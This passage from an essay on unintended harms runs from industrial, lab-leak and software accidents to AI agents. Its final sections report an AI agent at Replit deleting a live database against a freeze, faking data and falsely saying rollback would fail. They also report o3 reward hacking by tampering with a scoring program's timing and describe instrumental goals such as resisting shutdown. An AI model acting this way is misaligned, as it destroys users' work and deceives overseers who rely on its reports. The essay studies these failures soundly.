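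Shah is right that the word "accident" doesn't rule out blame. The commission on Three Mile Island had the word in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Krueger has the better argument about dividing risks into accidents and misuse, which he later said was his main target. Union Carbide's sabotage theory shows the harm this division can do, because a debate over whether Bhopal was an accident or a crime draws attention away from the plant's refrigeration. Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, defended a distinction between AI systems that do what their designers intended and those that don't. But he agreed that "accident versus misuse" was a poor way to divide the risk, since two countries' AI systems might wipe out humanity in a war that each side was only trying to win.

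Rob Bensinger warned in the same discussion that a researcher who hears a more accurate label, such as "recklessness risk", may decide that they don't feel reckless and stop listening. NASA's engineers don't seem to have felt reckless, and the same may be true of whoever missed the warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Law for people who mean no harm

Threats of punishment can deter people who want to do harm by making the plan less attractive, but they have much less effect on people who don't expect any harm. NASA's managers already had strong reasons to keep the seven astronauts alive, and the threat of a longer prison sentence would have added little.

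Liability can influence such people earlier, by making the risk itself expensive. If each firm in the example had to pay for all the damage it caused, skipping the tests would cost it $30 million on average and gain it at most $10 million, so both firms would test, whatever they intended. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. But liability works badly when the damage exceeds what a firm can pay, unless the law requires insurance. It also does little if managers believe that nothing will go wrong.

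Safety rules don't depend on managers' beliefs in the same way, because an inspector can act before anyone is hurt. According to the United Nations University, India passed a law after Bhopal that let inspectors test equipment and shut down dangerous operations, and made top managers liable for offences. Arizona, by contrast, had no process for checking the safety of Uber's tests before they began. The United States set up the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate. The NTSB also keeps investigation separate from blame, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

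Both liability and inspection require someone to work out who is responsible, which is difficult when AI agents copy themselves, work in groups and disappear after finishing a task. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. Months later the FBI arrives, because a swarm of agents from several companies had connected him through a defence contractor's network. Nobody had asked them to do this, and some of the agents no longer exist.

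Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Any action on its behalf would need a digital certificate, so courts could trace the action to the A-corp and its human owners. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented, which is close to ordinary negligence. The A-corp could also lose its own money. Arbel and colleagues expect this to influence the agents, conscious or not, because the agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals.

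The first part of the proposal is more convincing because tracing an action to its owner doesn't require a theory of what AI agents want. The second part assumes that agents will protect an A-corp's money much as managers protect a company's, and nobody has tested that on a large scale. An A-corp with almost no money would also have little to lose, like the bankrupt firm in the example, so the law would probably have to require insurance or minimum capital. Agents could still do harm without using a certificate, and Arbel and colleagues accept that the law would have to make A-corps compulsory rather than rely on voluntary adoption.

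## Unintended harms that spread or accumulate

The gas at Bhopal could kill only people within reach of 41 tonnes of poison, but other harms begin with much less. A virus or computer worm copies itself after it escapes, so a tiny release can become an enormous one. Pollution can build up from millions of ordinary acts, such as filling a car with petrol, even though no single act does noticeable damage. In both cases, the harm can grow far beyond what anyone planned or paid for.

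### Why a small release can be enough

Suppose an outbreak starts with N cases and each case causes R others on average. After n rounds of infection, the number of new cases in the latest round is

N × Rⁿ

If R is 2, a single case leads to about a million new cases in the 20th round. A release that infected 1,000 people at once would reach the same number in the tenth round. Infected people produce the rest of the virus themselves, so making the first release a thousand times larger would gain only ten rounds, or about a month if each round takes three days.

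If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last, and an outbreak that starts with N cases ends after about N/(1 − R) in total. With R at 0.5, 1,000 initial cases lead to about 2,000 in total. The toll therefore depends on the size of the first release, so an attacker who wanted mass deaths would have to infect a large share of the victims directly.

Real outbreaks don't keep doubling, because people become immune or change their behaviour. An outbreak that starts with one person can also die out by luck. If each person infects two others on average, and infections happen at random, the chance of this is about one in five. It is higher if a few people do most of the spreading. Governments can also reduce the number of people each case infects. In 1971 a Soviet test of smallpox as a weapon accidentally infected someone on a nearby ship, who carried the disease to a city in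 what is now Kazakhstan. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) reports that the authorities stopped the outbreak only by quarantining thousands of people for weeks and vaccinating more than 50,000.

### The influenza of 1977

H1N1 influenza disappeared from humans in 1957, when another kind of influenza replaced it. In May 1977 it reappeared in north-eastern China, then in the Soviet Union, and soon spread around the world. It mostly caused mild illness in people under about 25, who had never been exposed to it.

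*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the influenza virus closely matched strains from 1949–1950. Influenza changes as it passes from person to person, so a virus that had been circulating unnoticed for 27 years should have looked quite different. The simplest explanation is that somebody had kept it in a freezer.

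How the virus got out is less certain. It may have escaped from a laboratory, or from a trial of a vaccine made with a weakened live virus. Interest in influenza vaccines had surged after an outbreak of a different H1N1 strain at an American army base in 1976. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts that experts at a World Health Organization meeting that April urged extreme caution over live vaccines made from that strain, because the vaccine virus might spread. If a trial started the 1977 outbreak, the people running the trial were trying to protect the public, but they may have taken a risk that other scientists had already pointed out.

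Manheim and Lewis also list deliberate release as a possibility, but a virus that mostly gave young people a mild illness would have been a strange weapon, and nobody seems to have gained from its release.

A few researchers have defended a natural origin. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* argues that the virus seems to combine genes from two older human strains, which could have happened in nature, and that a laboratory would have noticed a leak and admitted it by now. The genetic argument doesn't settle much, because the same mixing could have happened in a laboratory. The second argument is weak, because a laboratory may not know that anything has escaped, and the Soviet government hid a different leak for 13 years. Another proposal, that dormant infections had become active again, conflicts with what is known about influenza, according to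 *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

The death toll is also uncertain. People often quote a figure of 700,000, but Dhawan and colleagues say that global estimates vary widely, and another influenza virus was circulating at the same time. Even so, this is probably the best example of a small mistake whose effects reached most of the world.

### Sverdlovsk and the record of accidents

In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk that was producing it for weapons, and the Soviet government hid the leak. Workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and because of a misunderstanding nobody replaced it before the machines started again. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

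Inhaled anthrax kills a large share of the people who catch it, but it doesn't normally pass from one person to another, so R was effectively zero. Most of the Sverdlovsk victims lived or worked within four kilometres of the plant. The anthrax was much deadlier than the 1977 influenza but spread far less. The Soviet state killed its own citizens unintentionally, although it was deliberately making a weapon of mass killing.

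Manheim and Lewis collected 71 events between 1975 and 2016 in which human activity exposed people or animals to dangerous pathogens. Only six entries in their table describe deliberate acts, and several of those are allegations. The rest are accidents or lapses, many involving a single infected laboratory worker or a missing sample.

Accidents were far more common, but they weren't clearly deadlier. Excluding the 1977 influenza, the accidents in the table killed about 110 people, nearly all of them in Sverdlovsk, while the six deliberate entries account for at least 87 deaths. At least 82 of these were from an anthrax epidemic in Rhodesia in the late 1970s. Manheim and Lewis treat it as an attack by the Rhodesian government, but *The Rhodesian Anthrax Epidemic* gives arguments that it was natural, including that almost all the cases were ordinary skin infections. If it was natural, only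 five deliberate deaths remain, all from the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001.

The failures of would-be attackers support the claim that deliberate harm needs skill and resources. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more money than almost any other terrorist group, but its 1993 anthrax attack in Tokyo hurt nobody. American investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a researcher in a government biodefence programme, who didn't need to build a weapons programme because he had taken the anthrax from his own laboratory.

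The list is certainly incomplete. Governments hide weapons programmes, and laboratories have reasons to keep quiet about mistakes. In an anonymous survey, Belgian laboratory staff reported 74 to 95 infections in addition to the three that had become public. Manheim and Lewis are moderately confident that research accidents are the most common kind of event, but they doubt that these are the most worrying. No recorded accident with one of the most dangerous pathogens has led to uncontrolled spread. Nobody has established the origin of COVID-19, so it can't be evidence for either side.

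There have been near misses with influenza too. In 2004 and 2005 a private company that made test kits sent thousands of laboratories the virus behind the 1957 pandemic instead of a harmless strain. No one is known to have caught it, but most people under 50 would have had little protection.

### Worms in computers

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. The Second Circuit wrote in *United States v. Morris* (1991) that he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, says he wanted to measure the size of the network. In both accounts, he did not want to stop anyone's computer from working.

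Morris knew that many copies on one computer would slow it down or crash it, so the program checked whether a computer already had a copy before installing another. But he worried that administrators would block the program by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he set it to install itself anyway one in seven times that a computer reported one.

This would have been a modest precaution if the checks were rare, but they were far more frequent than Morris had expected. A computer checked 70 times in an hour would gain about ten extra copies of the program, each of which would start checking other computers. Machines around the country froze or crashed. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the program, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

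GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, said the worm had reportedly infected up to 6,000 of more than 60,000 connected computers. That number seems to have started as a guess that a tenth of the machines were affected, and Clifford Stoll, who helped fight the worm, thought the true number was only a couple of thousand. Most sites were clear after two days, at a cost of between $200 and more than $53,000 each. The worm apparently did no permanent damage, but GAO warned that it could have done a great deal with a few changes to its program.

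Cornell's investigators found that Morris had shown "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences (Meredith, 1989, *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*). They suggested that he may have had no clear purpose. The finding of recklessness seems fair, because Morris had foreseen the danger of too many copies, built a safeguard against it and then weakened the safeguard without testing the result. He argued in court that he could be guilty only if he had intended the damage, but the judges held that intending to enter the computers without permission was enough.

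The 2017 worm NotPetya did the kind of damage GAO had warned about. According to the American and British governments, Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used. Russia denies responsibility. The worm looked like ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, but victims could not recover their files. It spread automatically through company networks and out of Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers, and the worm also hit the American drug maker Merck and Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

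NotPetya fits the claim about intent much better than Morris's worm does, because its makers had a state's resources and wanted to do harm. But they wanted to harm Ukraine, and were probably not also aiming at Rosneft. NotPetya would have spread the same way whether they foresaw and accepted the wider damage or failed to think about it.

### Leaded petrol

The harm from leaded petrol accumulated. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped it from igniting too early in the engine. This allowed car makers to build more powerful and efficient engines. The lead came out of the exhaust as fine particles, which people breathed in or swallowed with dust. Lead damages children's developing brains, and in adults it raises blood pressure and the risk of heart disease.

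A car that burned 2,000 litres of petrol a year, with half a gram of lead in each litre, gave off roughly a kilogram of lead a year. A hundred million such cars gave off about 100,000 tonnes. Doubling the number of drivers only doubles the lead, so harm that accumulates this way grows much more slowly than a virus spreads. It also lacks the obvious moment of disaster that might make people stop.

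Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1924 five workers died after exposure to the petrol additive tetraethyl lead at a refinery in New Jersey, and Thomas Midgley, who had helped develop it, had needed time off to recover from lead poisoning. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that the harm would come on so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before the public noticed. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended more research. For the next four decades, companies with a financial interest in the additive paid for much of that research.

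The evidence against leaded petrol became much stronger in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people carried far more lead than was natural, and in 1979, when the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman linked lead in children's teeth to lower intelligence scores. The United States began phasing out the fuel in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, almost a century after it first went on sale.

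McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that lead exposure, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or two to three points per person. Deaths are harder to count. The United Nations Environment Programme says that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year, but this figure comes from a model. Estimates of deaths from all sources of lead in 2019 range from 900,000 to 5.5 million, depending mainly on how strongly researchers think lead affects the heart.

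Nobody sold leaded petrol to harm children, but the sellers knew that the additive had killed workers, and they had heard experts warn of the danger to the public. Recklessness therefore describes their conduct better than bad luck does. Drivers released nearly all of the lead, and most of them did not know it was harmful.

### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used poisonous or flammable gases, and leaks had killed people in their homes. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, and they barely reacted with anything. Manufacturers later put them in air conditioners, spray cans and foam as well.

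Because almost nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules, one after another. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it leads to more skin cancer and cataracts.

In 1974, more than 40 years after CFCs were invented, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that they could destroy the ozone layer. CFC producers disputed the theory, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and eventually led to a worldwide phase-out. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around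 2040, and the Antarctic hole to take until about 2066.

There is no agreed count of the people CFCs have killed. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty phasing out CFCs, will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100, which gives some idea of the harm continued use would have caused.

The use of CFCs before 1974 is a better example of blameless harm than anything that happened at Bhopal or NASA. The inventors were trying to make refrigerators safer and succeeded, and it is hard to see what a reasonable person in 1928 should have done differently. Producers who continued after 1974 knowingly took a risk.

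### Comparing the tolls

The table compares deaths from deliberate and unintended harm. For the atomic bombings, it gives the low and high estimates that Wellerstein discusses. For the Banqiao dam in China, which collapsed after a typhoon in August 1975, the lower figure is the Chinese government's count of people who drowned, and the higher one, from Human Rights Watch, includes later deaths from famine and disease. The World Health Organization's figure for road deaths shows the harm from one familiar technology in a single year.

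| Event | Did anyone want the deaths? | When people died | Deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firebombing of Tokyo, 1945 | Yes | One night | 84,000–100,000 | Tokyo police; later estimates |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Yes | Within months, many at once | 110,000–210,000 | Wellerstein |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Yes | Mostly one morning | 2,977 | US government |
| Banqiao dam, 1975 | No | Hours, then months | 26,000–230,000 | Chinese government; Human Rights Watch |
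| Bhopal, 1984 | No, as far as anyone has shown | Days, then decades | 2,000–30,000 | Weisman; *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | No | Weeks | 66–105 | Dhawan and colleagues |
| Influenza, 1977 | Probably not | Months | Often given as 700,000 | No agreed count |
| Leaded petrol | No | Decades | Perhaps 1.2 million a year | United Nations Environment Programme |
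| Road crashes, 2021 | Very rarely | One year | 1.19 million | World Health Organization |
| CFCs | No | Decades | Unknown | No agreed count |

These numbers measure different things. Investigators can name almost everyone who died on 11 September, but nobody can attribute a particular heart attack to leaded petrol. The leaded petrol figure is an estimate of deaths avoided, which is only a rough guide to deaths caused. Dying of heart disease a few years early also differs from dying in a bombing as a child. The table leaves out whole wars, including the Second World War, which killed more than 50 million people, many of them deliberately. The events aren't a random sample either, so they can't show how often each kind of harm happens.

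Unintended harm has been very large, even allowing generously for error. Road crashes kill about 3,260 people on an average day, more than the attacks of 11 September did. Most of this harm happens slowly or through many small events in different places, so it rarely looks like a catastrophe.

The Banqiao dam failure shows that sudden mass death can be accidental. Even the Chinese government's figure is almost nine times the toll of the 11 September attacks. Human Rights Watch's high estimate is about 85,000 deaths from the flood itself, which would be close to the toll of the firebombing of Tokyo. The deadliest sudden events in the table were deliberate attacks, but an accident has had a death toll of the same order of magnitude.

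The disasters at Banqiao and Bhopal were sudden because people had stored a huge amount of water or poison close to where others lived. The dam's builders had spent years and a great deal of money trying to control floods, and Union Carbide had done the same to make pesticide. A storm was then enough to release the water at Banqiao, and some water in a tank was enough to release the poison at Bhopal.

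## What changes when machines act without waiting for a person

In several of the near misses described earlier, such as NORAD's false alarm in 1979, a fault could take effect only if a person decided to act on it. Automation can remove that decision, so that a fault takes effect before anyone has judged whether the system's output makes sense.

### Speed, authority and choice of steps

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out its own steps without a person approving each one. It depends on how fast the system acts, whether it is allowed to act without approval, and how much it decides what to do. A machine can have some of these features without the others. A navigation app chooses a route, but the driver makes every turn. A standing order at a bank pays the rent without further approval, but it follows a fixed instruction, and the customer has weeks to cancel it.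 An airbag inflates in a few hundredths of a second without approval, but it does not choose what to do.

Machines can act so fast that human intentions have no effect. Someone watching may see a mistake and want to stop it, but the damage is done before they understand it. Speed therefore tightens the coupling that Perrow described.

When a machine can act without waiting for a person, the human decision comes earlier. A tenant who sets up a standing order for her rent makes one general decision about future payments, without knowing what will have changed by the time they are made. If the landlord sells the flat, the bank may keep paying the old owner, although the tenant never decided to pay the wrong person.

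When a machine can choose the steps, a person may decide only on the goal. Someone who tells a booking program to get her to Rome as cheaply as possible intends to reach Rome, but she may never have thought about spending the night in an airport on the way.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On 1 August 2012, its software made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, found that the trouble began with code Knight had stopped using nine years earlier (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

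Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight Capital updated SMARS, its automated order router, for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight intended the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and reused the order marker that had once activated it. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed. On the eighth server, the marker still activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter to stop it.

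From 8:01 on the morning the programme started, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, which led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own.

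Senior staff saw the trades piling up in an internal account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty program, so its technicians tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a sudden fault, but the new code had kept Power Peg from running on those servers, and without it they began repeating orders too.

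Nobody involved had wanted this. The customers wanted to buy or sell modest numbers of shares, and the technician wanted to install an update. Whoever wrote Power Peg had given it a counter so that it would stop. The SEC found that Knight "willfully" broke a rule requiring brokers to control such risks, but in American securities law this means only that a person knows what they are doing, not that they know they are breaking a rule or want to hurt anyone. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

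The SEC's account fits negligence. A simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send out bad orders.

A clerk following the same faulty instruction could not have done so much damage. At one order every ten seconds, day and night, a clerk would need more than a year to make 4 million trades, and would probably have questioned the instruction on the first morning. As the SEC put it, speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Nobody had to assemble the money, computers and market access needed to do this harm, because Knight already had them. But nobody died, and Knight itself bore the $460 million loss, although other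 investors got better or worse prices than they should have.

### Therac-25

Software can also replace a physical barrier. The Therac-25 was a Canadian radiotherapy machine that could treat a tumour with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was extremely dangerous if the target was not in the way. Earlier models had physical interlocks that cut off the beam when the parts were in the wrong position. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left much of this job to software. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three of them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the best-known investigation of the accidents in 1993.

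At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed corrections that she finished within that time. Her screen showed the right treatment, but the machine was set up partly for X-rays and partly for electrons. It gave the patient an overdose, stopped, and displayed "Malfunction 54". Stops like this were common and usually harmless, so she pressed the key to continue, and the patient received a second overdose. The accident was more likely with an experienced operator, who could type the correction faster.

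The older Therac-20 had a similar software fault, but its hardware interlocks prevented overdoses, and the fault only blew an occasional fuse. It became deadly when the manufacturer left those interlocks out of the Therac-25. The company's engineers trusted the software, and at first they told hospitals that the machine could not have caused the injuries. This looks like negligence by people who were trying to build a better cancer treatment. The operator had chosen a safe treatment and seen it confirmed on her screen, but the machine delivered an overdose.

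### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people, even though a person was formally in charge. Patriot uses radar to find and classify targets, then fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who is unsure and does nothing therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode.

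Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the logic of the Patriot missile system's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War left too little time for people to control each step, and the mode's apparent success against them led the Army to rely on it.

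On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as a radar-homing missile flying straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) criticises the Patriot computer's very broad criteria for identifying such missiles, which covered missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had a fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew couldn't easily check what else was in the air because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

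The crew had about one minute to decide, using information that came almost entirely from the machine. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew meant to destroy their target, but they believed it was a missile attacking them, and they had followed their rules for self-defence.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before any launch. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The units under him were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. It killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White, who was flying back to his aircraft carrier, according to The Register (2004). Hawley thinks the officer either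 didn't know that his order would make the system fire or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley considers unfair hindsight.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition flights. The American Patriot system also made two mistaken shootdowns, or about one for every 20,000 flights. Because real targets were so rare, those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of the system's 11 engagements. A crew deciding whether to trust the system needed to know how often it was wrong when it reported a missile, and that rate was far higher than its error rate across all flights.

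Army training encouraged the crews to trust Patriot. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of their skill at tracking other aircraft. Hawley (2007) adds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that earlier tests had revealed classification errors, but this information never reached operator training.

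*Machine Failing*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, examines an earlier stage, when the Army bought the software. Contractors settled the main design before soldiers had a proper chance to test it, and changing it afterwards was difficult and expensive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. If so, adding an operator at the end may give people little control.

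More human control would not always have helped, though. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. *Machine Failing* puts part of the blame on the display, which made the crew work out the change in altitude themselves. Patriot's automation also had benefits in 2003, when the system stopped at least eight, and probably all nine, of the missiles it engaged.

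### Why supervision fails

Asking someone to watch the machine often fails to prevent harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of more than 200 incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found several reasons why.

The Patriot crews' training had encouraged automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A company that ran an English test for British visas used voice recognition to catch people who took the test for someone else. Over three years the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings. The company invalidated a result only if two employees agreed. The implausibly high figure should have made them doubt the software, but they still rejected more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann also suspects anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the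 first answer one sees.

Supervisors may also have good reasons to agree with a machine they distrust. In many American states, before prescribing certain drugs, doctors must consult NarxCare, a program that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Some police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences follow the scores, and some patients in severe pain struggle to get medicine they need.

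Even a sceptical supervisor can stop paying attention, as the operator in the Uber crash did. Engineers distinguish a person "in the loop", who must act before the machine goes ahead, from one "on the loop", who watches and can step in. Michael Vane, the general who asked Hawley's laboratory to examine the Patriot shootdowns, described supervising the system as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Improving the machine can make it harder to stay attentive, because the supervisor has even less to do.

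A machine can also hand control back too late. Hoffmann cites an American road safety regulator's finding that in many crashes a driver-assistance system had returned control less than one second before impact. At 70 mph a car travels about 31 metres in a second, and most drivers need more than a second to notice a hazard and brake. The driver was formally in control at the moment of the crash but had no real chance to prevent it.

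Hoffmann finds no easy solution to these problems. Explaining an AI system's answers sometimes makes people trust it too much, while people who know more about AI may reject its good advice along with the bad. Automatic limits avoid some of these problems. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to SMARS, the orders could have stopped without anyone watching a screen.

### From fixed rules to chosen means

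Knight's software, the Therac-25 and Patriot all followed rules that people had written. The results were unexpected, but investigators could trace them to particular instructions. An AI agent can instead receive a task in ordinary language and work out which files to change or which commands to run, so it can cause damage through a step that nobody wrote or even imagined.

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a freeze on all changes, and SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent had also been told to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to the AI Incident Database's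 *SaaStr*, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and test results.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier version. This was false, and The Stack points out that Replit's documentation said a rollback would reverse database changes. In a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", while Fortune says he recovered the data manually. He got it back either way, but the false message could have persuaded him not to try. A supervisor who relies on an agent's own report of the damage may act on false information, as a Patriot crew may when it relies on its screen.

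Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's messages, including one in which it wrote that it had "panicked". That message is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The deletion itself is better supported, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged it and called it unacceptable.

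Nobody at Knight had considered that Power Peg might run again. Lemkin, however, had anticipated unwanted changes and prohibited them, so the deletion went against his explicit instruction. He also called Replit a tool with flaws "like every tool", and a sceptic could reasonably treat the agent as faulty software. But the fault was that the agent carried out a destructive step that no person had selected.

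Lemkin's freeze didn't stop the agent because the agent still had access to the live database. He relied on a written instruction, much as the Therac-25's makers relied on software instead of a physical interlock. Masad said that Replit had begun automatically separating live databases from those used for development, and was working on a mode that would let users plan changes with the agent without risking their code. If the separation works, an agent that ignores an instruction during development can delete only the development copy.

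## How AI systems come to do harm nobody asked for

Developers train the model that underlies an AI agent such as Replit's instead of programming each of its steps. They choose a measure of success and adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it scores well. In reinforcement learning, a common way of doing this, the model attempts a task many times, and each adjustment makes whatever led to a high score more likely. Developers choose the tasks and the measure but not exactly what the model learns from them, and they can't simply read that from the numbers afterwards.

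An agent trained this way can end up planning towards a goal that no person chose. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting harm unintentional if whoever deployed the agent did not seek it. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company tells an agent to reduce the number of customers who cancel. The agent discovers that sending customers messages designed to make them feel guilty reduces cancellations, and it escalates until it is harassing them.

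### How training goes wrong

The company in that example used a flawed measure of success. Few cancellations usually mean that customers are satisfied, but an agent can also keep cancellations low by making people afraid to leave. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure.

In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that it had found reward hacking in about 30 per cent of OpenAI's o3 model's runs on a set of AI research tasks. One task was to make a program run faster. In one run, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring program had already worked out, returned that answer, and stopped the scoring program from timing it properly. METR found reward hacking in less than 1 per cent of runs on another set of tasks, apparently because the model couldn't see the scoring code there.

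Even when the reward measures the right thing, an AI system can learn the wrong goal if its training examples are too alike. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agent ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to reach the end, which during training had always earned the same reward as getting the coin. When researchers trained an agent with coins in many places, it learned to collect them.

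Large language models can also generalise wrongly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers had deliberately trained it to write insecure code, but they hadn't expected the hostility.

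An agent can also do harm while pursuing a harmless goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee is ready. Researchers call such steps instrumental goals. Money, access to computers and staying switched on are useful for almost any task, so an agent may pursue them even if nobody trained it to value them.

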